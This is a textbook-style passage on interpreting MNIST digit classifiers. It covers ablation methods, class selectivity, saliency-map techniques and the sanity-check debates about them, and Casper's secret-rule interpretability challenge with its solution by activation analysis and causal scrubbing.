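Unit 2 appears to decide the answer under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, because the two methods compare its activation with different baselines. The network needs some activation from unit 2 to answer 8, but the unit's average activation is enough. If the unit's activation is close to 0.4 on nearly every digit, it works mostly like a bias towards 8 and provides little information about this particular drawing.

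Setting a unit to zero is a poor way to ablate it if the unit is rarely off. The later layers then receive a value they hardly ever received in training, and the damage may come from that unfamiliar value instead of the missing information. Zero ablation also failed on the digit network described in the next section, which was trained with a secret labelling rule.

The mean can be just as unusual. If a unit's activation is 0 on three quarters of the digits and 4 on the rest, its mean is 1, which no digit produces. Mean ablation doesn't preserve the next layer's average output either. A unit in that layer that computes ReLU(h − 1) from this activation h averages 0.75 over the digits, but mean ablation fixes it at 0.

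*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that, in networks trained on small colour photographs, replacing feature maps with their means did significantly more damage than replacing them with zeros. One possible reason is that a ReLU unit often outputs zero but may rarely output its mean.

An activation borrowed from another image is always a value that the unit really produces, but the result depends on which image supplies it. If that image shares the property the unit detects, the classifier's answer barely changes, and the unit looks unimportant. If the two images differ in many ways, it is unclear which difference changed the answer. Borrowing from the same drawing with one stroke erased avoids most of these problems. The combination of activations may still be one that no real drawing produces, because the other units still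 respond to the stroke.

Every kind of ablation can miss units that do the same job. Suppose two units both detect an upper loop, with activations i₁ and i₂, and the next layer computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

When both activations are 1, y is 1. Setting only one of them to zero leaves y at 1, so each unit looks useless when tested alone. Setting both to zero reduces y to 0.

### Do units that favour one digit matter more?

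A unit that fires almost only for 8s looks important for recognising 8s. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such units matter more to a network than units that fire for many classes. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is its average activation on the class that activates it most, and b is its average activation on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on 8s and 1 on other digits has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that fires for one digit only has a selectivity of 1, and one that responds equally to all ten has a selectivity of 0.

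One study set each unit to zero in turn and recorded how much the loss on the test images rose. Its MNIST network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 128 units. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, so the two were almost unrelated. Many highly selective units had hardly any effect. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, where removing selective feature maps tended to do less damage.

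Selectivity was only part of the work, and several of its other results don't concern digits:

| Experiment | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set more and more units to zero | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner |
| Add random noise to all units | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Again, the memorising networks were more sensitive |
| Train with dropout, then remove units | MNIST | Dropout protected memorising networks only up to the share of units it had disabled in training |
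| Compare 200 networks of one design | CIFAR-10 | The five that did best on new images withstood removal better than the five that did worst |

Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or finding a unit's preferred input, may give a misleading picture of how a network works. Their selectivity result undermines the inference that a network needs a unit to recognise 8s because the unit responds to them. It doesn't show that all units matter equally, and it provides little evidence about strokes. A unit that detects a top bar would help with both 5s and 7s, so it would score lower on class selectivity than a unit for one digit. The researchers note that they didn't measure selectivity for features. They also averaged the damage over the whole test set, which hides a unit that is decisive for a few awkward 8s.

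Later work complicated the finding. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which removing single units gave the same result, but removing many together showed signs that selectivity is mildly beneficial. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that redundancy could explain the difference, as with the two loop units. It also cites a study in which removing units selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective ones, so the kind of selectivity matters.

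A more basic limit of ablation is that it shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that was present throughout training, not whether the network had to develop such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reports that, in a follow-up, they found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to naturalistic corruption of the images.

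### Three formulas for a heatmap

Contributions and ablation measure the effects of units. To trace an effect back to the input image, researchers use heatmaps, also called saliency maps. A heatmap scores every pixel of one image by its influence on a number S that the network computes. S can be a logit, the difference between two logits or the activation of a hidden unit.

The simplest heatmap is the gradient:

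heatmap = ∂S/∂x

Activation maximisation follows this gradient to change an image, whereas a heatmap shows the gradient for an unchanged image. The gradient is the unit's weight image for an active first-layer unit and zero everywhere for an inactive ReLU unit.

Gradient times input multiplies each of these values by the pixel's own value:

heatmap = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Unit A of the four-pixel network has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1). On the image (1, 0, 1, 0), its gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), and gradient times input is (1, 0, 1, 0). The first heatmap shows that ink in the right column would lower the activation. The second scores only the ink that is there, and its scores add up to 2, the unit's activation.

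Relevance propagation starts with the number S at its own unit and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its weighted sum:

rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼxᵢ / Σₖ wₖⱼxₖ) × rⱼ

In the three-unit example, the logit for 8 starts with a relevance of 2.6, and the hidden units receive amounts equal to their contributions, 1.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The same rule then divides these amounts among the units or pixels below.

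The rule becomes unstable when large terms cancel. If two inputs contribute 1 and −0.99 to a weighted sum of 0.01, they receive 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance. Practical versions modify the formula to prevent this. In a ReLU network without biases, the unmodified rule gives exactly the same heatmap as gradient times input.

A heatmap for a hidden unit explains its activation but not its effect on the answer. For the plain gradient, the heatmap for "3 minus 8" in the three-unit example is

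0.1 × (heatmap of unit 1) − 2 × (heatmap of unit 2) + 0.1 × (heatmap of unit 3)

The same holds for gradient times input. A stroke that stands out in unit 3's heatmap is therefore barely visible in the heatmap for the decision, while a faint mark in unit 2's heatmap may be the most prominent feature there.

### Turning an 8 into a 3 with an eraser

Like ablation, the gradient can miss a unit's contribution. When both loop units have an activation of 1, a small change to either leaves y at 1, so both gradients are zero, and so is gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to avoid this problem by comparing each activation with its value on a reference input, which for MNIST is a blank image.

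With both loop units at zero for the reference, the calculation for the formula y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) goes as follows:

1. The total inside the ReLU is 1 for the reference and −1 for the drawing, a change of −2.
2. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. Each unit of change in the total therefore counts as 0.5.
3. Each loop unit changed the total by −1, which counts as −0.5 in the ReLU's output and 0.5 in y.

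The two contributions add up to 1, the full change in y. This version is the Rescale rule. It has trouble when a unit needs two things at once, such as the smaller of two activations,

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

If i₁ is 3 and i₂ is 2, the Rescale rule assigns the whole result to i₂. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative inputs to the ReLU separately and averages the effect of each when added first and when added second. It assigns 1 to each activation, which is fairer because the result would be zero if either one were missing.

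Shrikumar and colleagues tested these rules on a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The test uses the heatmaps as instructions for an eraser:

1. For an image of an 8, compute one heatmap for the logit for 8 and one for the logit for 3.
2. Subtract the second from the first. High scores mark pixels that favour 8 over 3.
3. Set up to 157 of the highest-scoring pixels to zero, skipping any whose score isn't positive. This is 20% of the image.
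4. Measure how far the logit for 3 has risen relative to the logit for 8.

They did this for 1,000 images of the original digit, with both 3 and 6 as targets. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel produced larger shifts than the other methods. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, did badly, perhaps because it can't show evidence against a digit.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the reference and the image, then multiplies the average by the change in each pixel. It did about as well as gradient times input. Because averaging should help when gradients vanish, as they do for the two loop units, Shrikumar and colleagues inferred from the similar results that such cases are uncommon on MNIST. RevealCancel's advantage probably comes from something other than handling vanishing gradients. Using the Rescale rule in some layers made the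 results worse.

The eraser test checks a heatmap against what the network does, which is better than judging the heatmap by its appearance. But the test only removes ink, and turning a 3 into an 8 requires adding it, so erasing can't test whether a heatmap marks the right blank pixels. An 8 with scattered holes is also unlike any training image, so the damage itself may cause part of the change in the network's output.

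### Adding a constant to every pixel

A heatmap can also change when nothing about the decision does. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, took a fully connected MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and made a copy for images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. Blank pixels then have the value −1 and full ink the value 0. If m is the shift added to the image, changing each first-layer bias from b to b − w·m cancels it:

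w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The two networks have the same activations and predictions, and both are 98.3% accurate. The gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical heatmaps for the two networks, but gradient times input and relevance propagation produced different ones.

Unit A shows how large the change can be. Subtracting 1 from each pixel turns the image (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, −1, 0, −1). The unit's weights add up to zero, so its bias doesn't need to change, and its activation is still 2. But gradient times input changes from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 1), which moves the heatmap from the left column to the right one.

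Neither map is simply wrong, because the two use different baselines. Gradient times input implicitly compares the image with an input of zeros, as Shrikumar and colleagues note. In the original network, that input is a blank image, and the left column's ink accounts for the activation. After the shift, it is an image full of ink, and the activation comes from the right column being dark. Any program that normalises MNIST has the same effect to a lesser degree, because its blank pixels have the value −0.42 and can receive nonzero scores.

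Choosing an explicit reference helps. Integrated gradients gave the same heatmap for both networks when the reference was a black image, with every pixel at the lowest value in the data, but different heatmaps when the reference was all zeros.

The researchers then replaced the constant with a shift that varied across the image. They designed the shift so that gradient times input would show a hand-drawn cat, and limited it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The predictions were unaffected, but the heatmaps from gradient times input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either reference all showed a cat. Only PatternAttribution, which sets its reference using the covariance between inputs and outputs, did not.

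This was a deliberate attack that required access to the network's biases. Shifting the reference image by the same cat image would undo the attack, because it would restore the original difference between image and reference. A viewer who doesn't know how a program prepared its images can't make that correction.

### Random weights and random labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. A heatmap that looks the same for a trained network and an untrained one can't explain anything that came from training.

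The study used two MNIST networks. One was convolutional, with 32 and then 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units, and was 99.2% accurate. The other was fully connected, with 2,500 and 1,500 hidden units, and was 98.7% accurate. One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared each new heatmap with the original. The study repeated this test on networks trained on clothing images and photographs. The gradient heatmaps changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation heatmaps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were randomised.

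In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the same network designs until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. These networks had memorised arbitrary labels and were no better than guessing on new digits. Yet on a test image of a 0, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Gradient times input and integrated gradients changed the signs of many scores, but the 0 remained clearly visible. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake these pictures for real explanations.

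The reason is simple for MNIST. Most pixels are zero, and anything multiplied by zero is zero, so gradient times input can light up only where there is ink. Take an image with the pixels (1, 0, 1):

| Network | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | (0.4, −0.9, −0.2) | (0.4, 0, −0.2) |
| Random | (−0.3, 0.8, 0.5) | (−0.3, 0, 0.5) |

Both heatmaps show the first and third pixels and leave the second blank. Many displays ignore the signs of the scores, which makes the two heatmaps look even more alike. Seeing the digit's outline in such a heatmap is therefore not evidence that the network has found the digit's important strokes. Only the signs and relative sizes of the scores along the ink can show whether it has.

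*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found the same effect on an image of a 3. The digit stayed visible in the gradient times input map even when the network had been trained on random labels. The paper's modified version of the method removed the 3 from the map.

### Objections to the random-weight test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the fault lies in the test, and that MNIST is a bad dataset for it because each image contains only one object. A correct heatmap for a trained network should highlight the digit. An untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit, so similar heatmaps for the two networks could both be correct.

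Researchers built tasks in which a correct heatmap had to differ from that of an untrained network. In one, they deleted half of the digit from about half the images and trained a network to identify the damaged images. In another, they added a rectangle, a hollow circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and neither heatmap looked like the one for random weights. The plain gradient did equally well.

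Yona and Greenfeld show that guided backpropagation heatmaps can change with training. But they judged the heatmaps by eye, and they accept that for the ordinary digit task, trained and random networks produce nearly the same heatmaps. Someone inspecting an ordinary digit classifier therefore still can't use the method to see what training has added.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several developers of relevance propagation, raise a different objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They point out that pure noise gets a top score on the test. Two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity, so a method that produced only noise would seem extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be why they score so well.

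Randomising weights from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact at first. If the output of those layers doesn't depend on a pixel, the network's output can't either, so a faithful heatmap must score that pixel zero both before and after randomisation. Channels with high activations are also likely to still strongly influence the output under random weights. A good method should therefore produce somewhat similar heatmaps before and after randomisation.

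Binder and colleagues supported this with a test closer to DeepLIFT's erasure test, replacing patches of photographs with blurred copies and checking whether the heatmap predicted the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the random-weight test. The experiments used networks for photographs, so the ranking may differ on digits. Binder and colleagues dispute only that the amount a heatmap changes when the weights are randomised measures its quality, not that a heatmap should depend on the weights.

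DeepLIFT did better when *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) re-ran the test. Every method that backpropagates gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to random weights. The paper suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, which fits Binder and colleagues' worry that noise helps a method pass.

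The test is still used despite these objections. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier, finds little similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the network uses the highlighted regions. The test doesn't support that conclusion, since heatmaps of static would give the same result. A stricter check, which Birchfield (2026) includes in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, is to plant a known shortcut in the training images and see whether the heatmap highlights it.

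## A digit network with a secret labelling rule

Visualisations of an ordinary digit classifier may suggest an explanation of how it works, but there is no known correct explanation to check it against. In February 2023, MIT researcher Stephen Casper set a challenge that had a known answer. He relabelled the MNIST images using a secret yes-or-no rule, trained a small convolutional network on the new labels, and asked others to work out the rule by studying the network.

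Casper writes in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he wanted to test mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers step by step. He thought researchers in this field too often picked networks and tasks that suited their methods. In his challenge, participants could not choose the task. Others have since adopted the format. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, for instance, offers a small trained network to reverse-engineer each month, though its tasks involve lists of symbols or numbers instead of images.

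Entrants received the trained network and the MNIST images but not the new labels. Casper told them that there were two labels, that one sentence could describe the rule, and that the network got 95.58% of the test images right. His last hint was a picture of a handwritten 1. Each label applied to about half the images. Casper called the labels 1 and 0, but "yes" and "no" are harder to confuse with digits.

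Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge in about 24 working hours at a weekend hackathon. Heimersheim published their solution, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, in May under his forum name (StefanHex, 2023). The network it describes has two convolutional layers with pooling, which produce 400 numbers. These feed a layer of 200 ReLU units, which feeds two logits. Nearly all of the solution concerns the 200-unit layer.

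### A V-shaped cloud of points

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first used PCA to project each image's 200 activations onto a plane. The plane kept about 90% of the variance, far more than a two-dimensional plot of a hidden layer usually does. The points formed a V, with the images that the network labelled "no" at the corner and the images that it labelled "yes" along the two arms.

A tiny network shows how such a shape can arise. Suppose the images have four pixels and the secret picture is a bright left column, (1, 0, 1, 0). The hidden layer contains unit A, with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), and a unit with the opposite weights. The lead of "yes" over "no" is the sum of their activations minus 1:

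| Image | Unit A | Opposite unit | Lead of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left column, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right column, (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Top row, (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Faint left column, (0.3, 0, 0.3, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |

The two weighted sums always have opposite signs, so no image can activate both units. Every point therefore lies on one of the two axes, and the axes form a V. An image that resembles neither column falls at or near the corner and gets a "no".

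The V in the real network suggested that it similarly detects two things that never occur together and outputs "yes" for either. Neither PCA axis isolated one of these things, since one axis ran across the plot from arm to arm and the other measured height above the corner. So Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fitted a line to each arm and used the directions of those lines instead.

### Clearer pictures from single units

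They then tried to interpret the directions by constructing images that maximised each arm, each PCA axis and the lead of "yes" over "no", but the results were unclear.

The image for the lead may be unclear because two opposite images both produce a strong "yes", just as the contrast detector |x₁ − x₂| has two opposite preferred inputs. A single constructed image can't show both. This doesn't explain why the images for the separate arms were also unclear.

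Constructing an image for each of the 200 units worked better. Many of the images showed a 1, drawn in either positive or negative values. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that a few units dominated each arm's direction, and these were the units with the clear images. The units along one arm had images of a 1 with some stripes, and those along the other had images of a 1 in negative values.

This gave them the idea that the network was measuring how much an image resembled a 1. They fed it the hint picture, and the resulting point lay further out along the right arm than any other. They next looked at the MNIST image furthest out along the left arm, but it was a 0, which didn't help. They then inverted the hint picture by replacing every pixel value x with 1 − x, and the resulting point fell exactly in line with the left arm.

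MNIST contains no bright images with a dark 1, so the top dataset images could not have shown what activated the left-arm units most. The constructed images could show this because the search was not limited to MNIST images.

Judging by the outgoing weights, every unit with a noticeable effect raised the lead of "yes" over "no", whereas in an ordinary classifier some units support each class. The network therefore seems to have no detectors for "no" images and to answer "no" whenever it detects neither pattern strongly enough. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn eventually sorted the layer into 48 "1" detectors, 31 "anti-1" detectors and 121 units that did nothing useful.

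### Turning the detectors into a rule

The network compares images with a 1, but stating its rule also requires an exact measure of similarity and exact thresholds. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found these by trial and error. For each candidate measure, they checked whether it cleanly separated the network's "yes" and "no" images and how closely it tracked an image's position along the first PCA axis. The second check gave a degree of fit, so they could use it to tell which of two imperfect candidates was closer to what the network computed.

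The measure they settled on is a dot product. If t is the hint picture and x is the image to be labelled, the score is

s = Σ x(t − ½)

where the sum runs over all the pixels. Ink where the hint picture has full ink counts +½, and ink where it has none counts −½. The rule is

"no" if −17,305 < s < −7,762, and "yes" otherwise

About 17,000 images score above this band, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it. The rule matches the network's answer for 96.2% of images.

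The size of the thresholds implies that the pixels of x run from 0 to 255. Dividing the thresholds by 255 and doubling them shows that an image gets a "no" when the ink outside the hint picture's 1 exceeds the ink inside it by about 61 to 136 full pixels.

An average MNIST digit has only about 100 full pixels of ink, so the amount of ink matters a good deal, whatever the shape. A thin 7 can get a "yes" because it has too little ink to reach 61, and a 0 drawn with a thick pen can get one because its score exceeds 136. A blank image also gets a "yes", because its score is 0. The name "1 detector" therefore slightly overstates how selective these units are, since they may also respond to images that merely have little ink in the wrong places. Feeding the network a blank image and some very thin digits would test this.

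### Why the dot product matches Casper's rule

Casper's own rule is written in terms of L1 distance rather than a dot product. The L1 distance between an image x and the hint picture t is the sum of |x − t| over all the pixels. Images at a small or large distance are labelled "yes", and images at a medium distance are labelled "no".

The two rules are nearly the same. Let x be between 0 and 1, and suppose for now that every pixel of t is either 0 or 1:

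- If t = 0, then |x − t| = x.
- If t = 1, then |x − t| = 1 − x.

The expression t − 2x(t − ½) gives the right answer in both cases. Adding it up over all the pixels gives

Σ|x − t| = Σt − 2Σx(t − ½) = Σt − 2s

Σt, the total ink in the hint picture, is the same for every image, so the distance is a fixed number minus twice the score. A higher score therefore means a smaller distance, and a band of medium scores corresponds to a band of medium distances.

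If t is the left column (1, 0, 1, 0), the top row (1, 1, 0, 0) differs from it in two pixels, so the distance is 2. The score is ½ − ½ = 0 and the total ink in t is 2, so the formula also gives 2 − 0 = 2.

The real hint picture has grey pixels along its edges, where the formula can overstate the distance. For a single pixel, the error is

2 × (smaller of x and t) × (1 − larger of x and t)

This error is zero if either pixel is fully black or fully white, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both are mid-grey. Errors therefore arise only where a grey edge in the image overlaps a grey edge in the hint picture, which happens at few of the 784 pixels.

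The derivation matters because the proposed rule's 96.2% match with the network could not have shown that the rule was correct. The network disagrees with Casper's labels on 4.4% of test images, and the proposed rule disagrees with the network on 3.8%. If both rates applied to the same set of images and no image had both disagreements, the proposed rule would be wrong on about 8% of them. A rule that reproduced the network's mistakes would match the network better but Casper's labels worse. Casper confirmed the solution, and the algebra shows why a rule in a different form could be correct.

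### Why zero ablation failed

A rule that predicts the network's answers may not correctly describe how the network reaches them. To test their account of the detectors, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first set each group's activations to zero. They expected this to remove the "yes" answers that the group supported. Instead, setting the "anti-1" detectors to zero made the network answer "yes" to almost every image.

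They explain that the baseline for these detectors is "below zero". In their plot, the negative quantity is the group's contribution to the lead of "yes" on images that don't resemble the inverted 1. It can't be the activations after ReLU, which are never negative. Replacing a negative contribution with zero raises the lead, so the network behaves as if it had partly detected the pattern.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the "anti-1" group contributes −3 to the lead when it detects nothing and 2 when it detects a thick 0, and everything else adds 1:

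| Image | Lead without ablation | Group's contribution set to 0 | Group's contribution set to its minimum, −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digit | −2, "no" | 1, "yes" | −2, "no" |
| Thick 0 | 3, "yes" | 1, "yes" | −2, "no" |

The experiment was meant to remove the detection of the thick 0 without changing the answer for the ordinary digit. Setting the contribution to its minimum does this, but setting it to zero changes the answer for the ordinary digit.

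Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ablated units by replacing each one's activation with the lowest value it takes on any image in the dataset. They split the images into those closer to the 1 and those closer to the inverted 1. On the images closer to the inverted 1, ablating the "anti-1" detectors reduced the share of correct labels to 50%, while ablating the "1" detectors had hardly any effect. On the other images, the effects were reversed. Ablating both groups of detectors ruined performance on both sets of images.

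The network was probably not guessing when it scored 50%, although they describe that figure as random chance. If it has lost its only means of detecting a "yes" image, it should answer "no" every time. It would still be right about half the time, because roughly half the images on each side are a "no". This fits the idea that "no" is the default answer.

Ablating whole groups also kept redundancy from hiding the effect, as it does when only one of the two loop units is removed.

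### Swapping activations between images

The strictest test used causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the replacement shouldn't matter. If the explanation is right, the network's answers should stay the same.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's explanation divides images into three ranges by score: low (like the inverted 1), middle and high (like the 1). It implies that the following swaps are harmless:

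| Units | Image being labelled | Source of the borrowed activation |
|---|---|---|
| 121 unused units | Any | Any image |
| 48 "1" detectors | Low or middle | Any other low or middle image |
| 48 "1" detectors | High | An image with nearly the same score |
| 31 "anti-1" detectors | Middle or high | Any other middle or high image |
| 31 "anti-1" detectors | Low | An image with nearly the same score |

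They made all these swaps at once, so no unit in the layer kept its original activation. For a thick 0, the "1" detectors might receive their activations from an ordinary 5, the unused units from a random 3, and the "anti-1" detectors from another thick 0.

The network gave the same answer as before for 93% to 94% of images. The result depended little on how strictly "nearly the same score" was defined. In tests with values from 0.01% to 10%, the share fell below 93% only at tolerances above 1%.

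If the activations had been borrowed entirely at random, the answers would have agreed only about half the time, because the two labels are about equally common. The result is strong evidence that the three groups and the score account for most of what this layer does. But 6% to 7% of the answers changed, so the groups and the score don't account for all of it. The 121 "unused" units may have small effects, for example, or the boundaries between the ranges may be less sharp in the network than in the rule.

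The account also explains only what the 200 units respond to and how they determine the answer, not how the two convolutional layers before them turn pixels into a measure of similarity to a 1.

### Recovering the rule from weights alone

Pearce and colleagues returned to the task in 2024 with a network of their own design. They objected that the 2023 solution combined several methods, each of which took insight to apply, and needed both the MNIST images and the hint. They wanted to read the rule from the weights without running any images through the network.

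Their network used a bilinear layer, so they could break the "yes" output minus the "no" output down exactly into eigenvectors and draw these as images. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector looked like the target 1. The other eigenvalues were at or close to zero. Because the layer squares an image's match with this eigenvector, both the 1 and its inverse produce a high value, while an image that partly matches each produces a low one.

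Two much weaker eigenvectors appeared to reflect slight overfitting, and one of them seemed to penalise diagonal shapes. Both disappeared when the researchers trained the network with stronger regularisation.

Unlike their other digit networks, this one worked much better with biases. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to the threshold that the network must learn. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's version of the rule shows what is required. The middle of their "no" band is at about −12,534, and each edge is about 4,772 away from it, so the rule becomes

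"yes" if (s + 12,534)² > 4,772²

The score s is a weighted sum of pixels, so a bilinear layer can compute the left-hand side with a single hidden unit, as long as it has a bias of 12,534. If the layer could only square s without a bias, the "no" band would have to be centred on zero, which is the score of a blank image.

The formula also shows that this was a favourable test for the method, because a single squared match with one picture is the rule a bilinear layer represents most simply. The ten-digit networks in the same study needed several eigenvectors per digit.

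The 2023 solution is also not quite comparable, because Casper had already published the rule and Pearce and colleagues were checking their method against a known answer. They state that the method does not work on Casper's original network. They also describe the rule differently, as cosine similarity to the target or its inverse. Cosine similarity ignores how strong the ink is. In the four-pixel example, a faint left column, (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), has a perfect cosine similarity of 1 with the full left column, but its L1 distance from that column is 1 instead of 0. The two rules would therefore label some faint or thin digits differently.

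### How much the hint gave away

Casper regrets providing the hint picture, because it allowed one person to find the rule by experimenting with the network without looking inside it. Someone who suspects that the picture is a template can feed the network images at various distances from it and watch the answer go from "yes" to "no" and back to "yes". Finding the right rule therefore did not prove here that someone had understood the hidden units. The evidence connecting Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule to the inside of the network comes from the ablation and swapping tests.

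Casper is confident that they would have succeeded without the hint. Their constructed images suggested a 1 before they placed the hint picture on the plot. But they used that picture to confirm the right arm, inverted it to identify the left arm, and included it in the final formula. The constructed images, which had stripes and varied from unit to unit, might have led them to "similar to a 1" without revealing which 1. A template averaged from many 1s would probably have matched the labels less well.

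The challenge was not trivial even with the hint. Several people told Casper they had got stuck. One researcher who later studied the companion challenge had guessed that one label meant that an image slanted slightly from top left to bottom right.

Casper's network may also be easier to interpret than an ordinary digit classifier. In January 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that it had failed to understand MNIST networks with a hidden layer, whose units appeared "inscrutable". The team suggested superposition as one possible cause. Casper's network had to compute only one quantity, the distance from a single picture, so 79 units could be split between two roles. A network that distinguishes ten digits must represent many more properties of an image in the same layer.

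### A companion network that didn't learn its rule

Casper set another challenge at the same time, which had no images. He trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to label pairs of whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112. The secret rule was a short program that added and subtracted points under various conditions, such as adding 3 points if x² was less than 200√y. It gave the label 1 if the total was zero or more. The network trained on half of the pairs and labelled about 97% of the others correctly.

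Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out a mechanism for this network too. In their account, the network stores numbers for each possible x and each possible y, adds them to produce two scores, and gives the label 1 when both scores exceed their thresholds. A swapping test based on this account preserved about 94% of the network's answers, similar to the result for the digit network.

But they did not recover Casper's program, and they argued that nobody could read it from the weights because the network had never learned it. The network had memorised the training pairs in a compressed form and filled in the gaps between them. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He took the result as evidence against the hope that researchers could learn about the world by studying a network that performs well. Fully understanding this network would reveal how it labels pairs, but not the program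 that generated the labels.

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* disputes this account. It treats the pairs as a grid with one row for each x, and proposes that the network learns a pattern for each row, such as "0 on the left, then 1". Individual hidden units would mark the left part, the right part or the whole of certain rows. With all but four deliberately chosen units out of 1,024 set to zero, the network gave the same answers as the full network for 98.7% of pairs. The paper argues that if this account is right and the earlier one is wrong, then a wrong explanation passed causal scrubbing.

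Casper found the newer account compelling but did not reject the older one. Both accounts may describe the same calculation at different levels of detail, since units that mark parts of rows could together produce the two scores. A swapping test checks whether the distinctions in an explanation are enough to preserve the network's answers, and more than one set of distinctions can pass.

As another check, the researcher behind the newer account set a transformer's weights by hand to carry out a similar procedure. The hand-built network reproduced Casper's program perfectly, which proves that such a procedure can work but not that the trained network uses it.

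## When inspection explains a decision

An explanation of one classification answers a question such as "why 8 rather than 3?" It must be faithful, meaning that it describes what the network computed, and it must identify what change would have altered the result.

The invented layer of three units, in which a dim unit decided between 3 and 8, is simple enough for a complete answer. If h is the activation of unit 2, then

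logit for 3 − logit for 8 = 0.5 − 2h

On that drawing h was 0.5, so the 8 led by 0.5. The network would have answered 3 if h had been below 0.25.

This is enough for someone who can change activations, but a person looking at the drawing also needs to know which ink raised h. Suppose unit 2 responds to strokes that close the left side of a digit. Then the network answered 8 because the left side was closed. If erasing part of those strokes lowered h below 0.25 without changing the other two units, the network would have answered 3.

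*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes counterfactual explanations, which identify what to change to get a different outcome. Researchers usually look for the smallest realistic change. Realism matters because faint static spread over the whole image might also change the classifier's answer from 8 to 3, but the user would learn nothing about strokes from it.

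### From a picture to an explanation

Someone who points to a picture of unit 2 and says that the network answered 8 because the left side was closed relies on six premises:

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The picture shows what the unit responds to | Activations on many other images, including edited ones that could prove the description wrong |
| The description holds for this drawing | The unit's activation before and after erasing the left side of this drawing |
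| The unit affected this decision | Its contribution to the difference between the two logits, or an ablation |
| The described units together account for the output | Swaps of activations that the account treats as equivalent, with the answers unchanged |
| No rival account fits equally well | A search for other accounts that pass the same tests |
| People who see the pictures predict the classifier better | A test of people's predictions with and without the pictures |

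Each premise needs its own evidence. The picture may be misleading, since Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's preferred input needn't reveal how it responds to other images. Even if the picture is right in general, a smudge may have activated the unit on this drawing. And if the unit did respond to the left side, it may have had almost no effect on the logits, or it may have contributed a tenth of the 8's lead, with the rest coming from units that nobody described.

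Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's swaps on the secret-rule network are good evidence that the described units account for the output, but a different explanation might also pass the same test.

### Several accounts of the same network

A tiny invented network shows how two accounts can fit the same activations. Its task is exclusive or (XOR), which means answering "yes" if exactly one of two pixels is bright. It has two hidden units:

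E = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

G = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

The output is 3E − 2G, and a positive output means "yes":

| Image | E | G | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
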